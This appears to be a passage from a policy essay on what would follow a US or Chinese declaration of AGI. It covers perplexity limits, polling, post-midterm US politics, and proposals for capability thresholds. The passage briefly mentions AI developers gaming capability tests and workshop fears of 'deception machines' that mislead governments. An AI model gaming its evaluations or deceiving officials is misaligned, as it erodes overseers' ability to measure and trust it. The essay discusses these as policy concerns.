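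Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before seeing each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the N words that actually appeared probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a passage has three words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. (In practice, models predict fragments of words, so a fair comparison has to correct for how each model splits up the text.)

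A perplexity limit has advantages over a test for AGI because it is a single number, needs no judges and does not depend on anyone's idea of intelligence. But it can't show when AI reaches human level. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that even small models of the time were better than people at this task, although nobody would have called them AGI. The companies would have to choose the limit by looking at what models with a given perplexity can do.

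Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's last objection is probably the most serious. Reinforcement learning, which Moonshot used heavily for K3.1 Pro, can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Companies that had reached a perplexity limit could therefore keep improving their models in ways perplexity does not measure.

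The proposal is still useful to diplomats because two rival companies have started to argue about a measurement and have exchanged numbers, which neither government has done. A joint limit could combine perplexity with tests of hacking, biological research and AI research. It would also need to include Chinese companies, since American officials would see a limit on American companies alone as an advantage for DeepSeek.

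### Public opinion

American polls show strong support for rules on AI. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. A poll for the Future of Life Institute the same year found that 64% thought people should either never build superhuman AI or wait until it was proven safe.

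Few polls ask directly about racing China. A 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute did, and found that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Half of the voters thought the United States should use its lead to stop any country from building such a system, through safety restrictions and tough testing. Only 23% wanted to build it as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China.

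The wording of the institute's question probably increased support for caution, because it described caution as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign enemies, which few people would oppose. Both the institute and the Future of Life Institute also campaign for stronger AI safety policy. The Gallup question is more neutral, and its result also favors caution.

None of these surveys asked what people would want if China had already announced AGI. An announcement might make racing more popular by raising fears of falling behind, as Sputnik helped win support for science spending. It might also make people more afraid of AI itself. A pollster could test this cheaply by telling one group of respondents that China had declared AGI, telling another group nothing, and asking both about the same policies. A third group could be told that China had declared AGI but that American experts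 disputed the claim.

Chinese attitudes to AI seem more favourable than American ones. Stanford's 2025 AI Index reported an Ipsos survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. Beijing might therefore expect a declaration to cause more pride than alarm at first. However, the Chinese sample was younger, more urban and better educated than the population, and opinions of AI products don't show how people would feel about a machine that could do their jobs.

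### After the 2026 midterms

The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* found that AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favoured stronger safety rules did well.

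These results would affect what follows an American declaration. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI from the new Congress. If Trump declared AGI in 2027, Democratic committee chairs could call the developer's executives to testify under oath about what the system could do, and could demand test results that the White House had not published. That gives the administration another reason to avoid a weak claim. The testimony and test results would also give the public and Beijing much better evidence than a presidential speech.

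A Chinese declaration would divide Congress less predictably. Members who want safety rules could treat it as proof that the danger had arrived, while others could call for faster development and fewer rules. Some could support both tighter chip controls and stronger testing at home. Strong AI legislation has become much more likely, according to Transformer, but it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Even an alarming announcement might therefore lead to hearings and executive orders before new laws.

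Declaring AGI would also lead people to expect government help for workers who lost jobs to it. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society, and legislators could start these before anyone reached AGI. Without such a plan, a government that announced AGI would be warning workers of a threat without offering them help.

### Credible, disputed and false declarations

The effects of a declaration would depend heavily on whether others believed it, and for how long. In the table, a credible declaration is true and comes with evidence that the rival accepts. A disputed one may be true, but the rival and many experts reject it. A false one persuades people at first but is later disproved.

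| Area | Credible | Disputed | False, then exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Few automatic changes | Few automatic changes | Few automatic changes |
| Export controls and secrecy | The rival tightens both quickly | Officials tighten them as a precaution | New controls probably outlast the claim |
| US–China talks | More urgent, but with a wider gap in power | Slowed by arguments about evidence | Later warnings from the claimant lose credibility |
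| The rival's AI programme | Much more money and pressure to catch up | A smaller increase, partly in secret | Money is already committed |
| American politics | Pressure for strong laws and help for workers | Each party uses the claim for its existing aims | Investigations and embarrassment |
| Chinese politics | Pride, then questions about jobs | State media defend or ignore the claim | Censors limit discussion of the failure |
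| Economic and military power | Could change greatly, over years | Changes only if the system is real | No lasting gain, and a stronger rival |

These are judgements based on the incentives and precedents, not forecasts. The disputed column describes the most likely outcome, because it is hard to prove AGI to a rival without giving the rival access to it. A false declaration might do the most lasting damage, because governments rarely cancel a large programme as soon as its original reason disappears, as the missile gap showed.

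### Should one milestone trigger policy?

In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gathered about 80 people at the US Capitol to discuss AGI and national security. They included two Democratic members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, and experts from RAND, Carnegie and industry. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (FAS, 2026) reports broad agreement that the risks grow as AI systems reason better, act more independently and take over more research and planning, and don't depend on a single milestone.

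Participants thought definitions based on benchmarks had little use in security policy, but their descriptions of AGI varied. One speaker imagined "millions of programmers" limited only by computing power. Another expected "deception machines" that would leave governments unsure what was true, and a third cared most about whether AI could automate AI research. Each description would lead officials to focus on a different danger. FAS therefore suggested operational thresholds, such as whether a system can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or contribute meaningfully to military decisions.

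It also listed steps that would be useful whatever happened with AGI, including independent government testing, secure ways for companies to report incidents, and a coordination hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. Participants doubted that a state-run "Manhattan Project" would work, because AI research is mostly private, open and international.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, co-organised and funded the event, so it is unsurprising that the attendees were worried about advanced AI. But events in 2026 support the main argument, because officials would have acted too late if they had waited for AGI. Carnegie notes that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Washington responded that summer with its order on cyber defence and model testing, well before OpenAI's president spoke of an AGI era.

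The case for one clear threshold is mostly political. When danger increases gradually, a busy legislature has no obvious moment to act. If Kreps is right about the danger of the ambiguous period before AGI, a threshold that both governments recognised could also reduce miscalculation. It would help them coordinate too, because a promise to stop at a specific point is easier to keep than a promise to be careful.

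AGI would be a poor choice for that line, because governments could not agree when anyone had crossed it. Much of the benefit of a clear threshold comes from deciding in advance what happens when a model crosses it, and governments can do that for narrower abilities too. The two governments could agree, for example, that when a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help, its developer must tell both of them and restrict access until testers have checked its safeguards. Developers would still try to game the tests for these abilities, as the argument over perplexity shows, so officials would have to replace the tests regularly.

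An AGI declaration could still help by drawing public attention. A legislature that had already drafted rules for specific dangers could use that attention to pass them, much as Sputnik helped supporters of older ideas in 1958. Without drafted rules, a legislature would probably spend the first few weeks arguing about whether the announcement was true.
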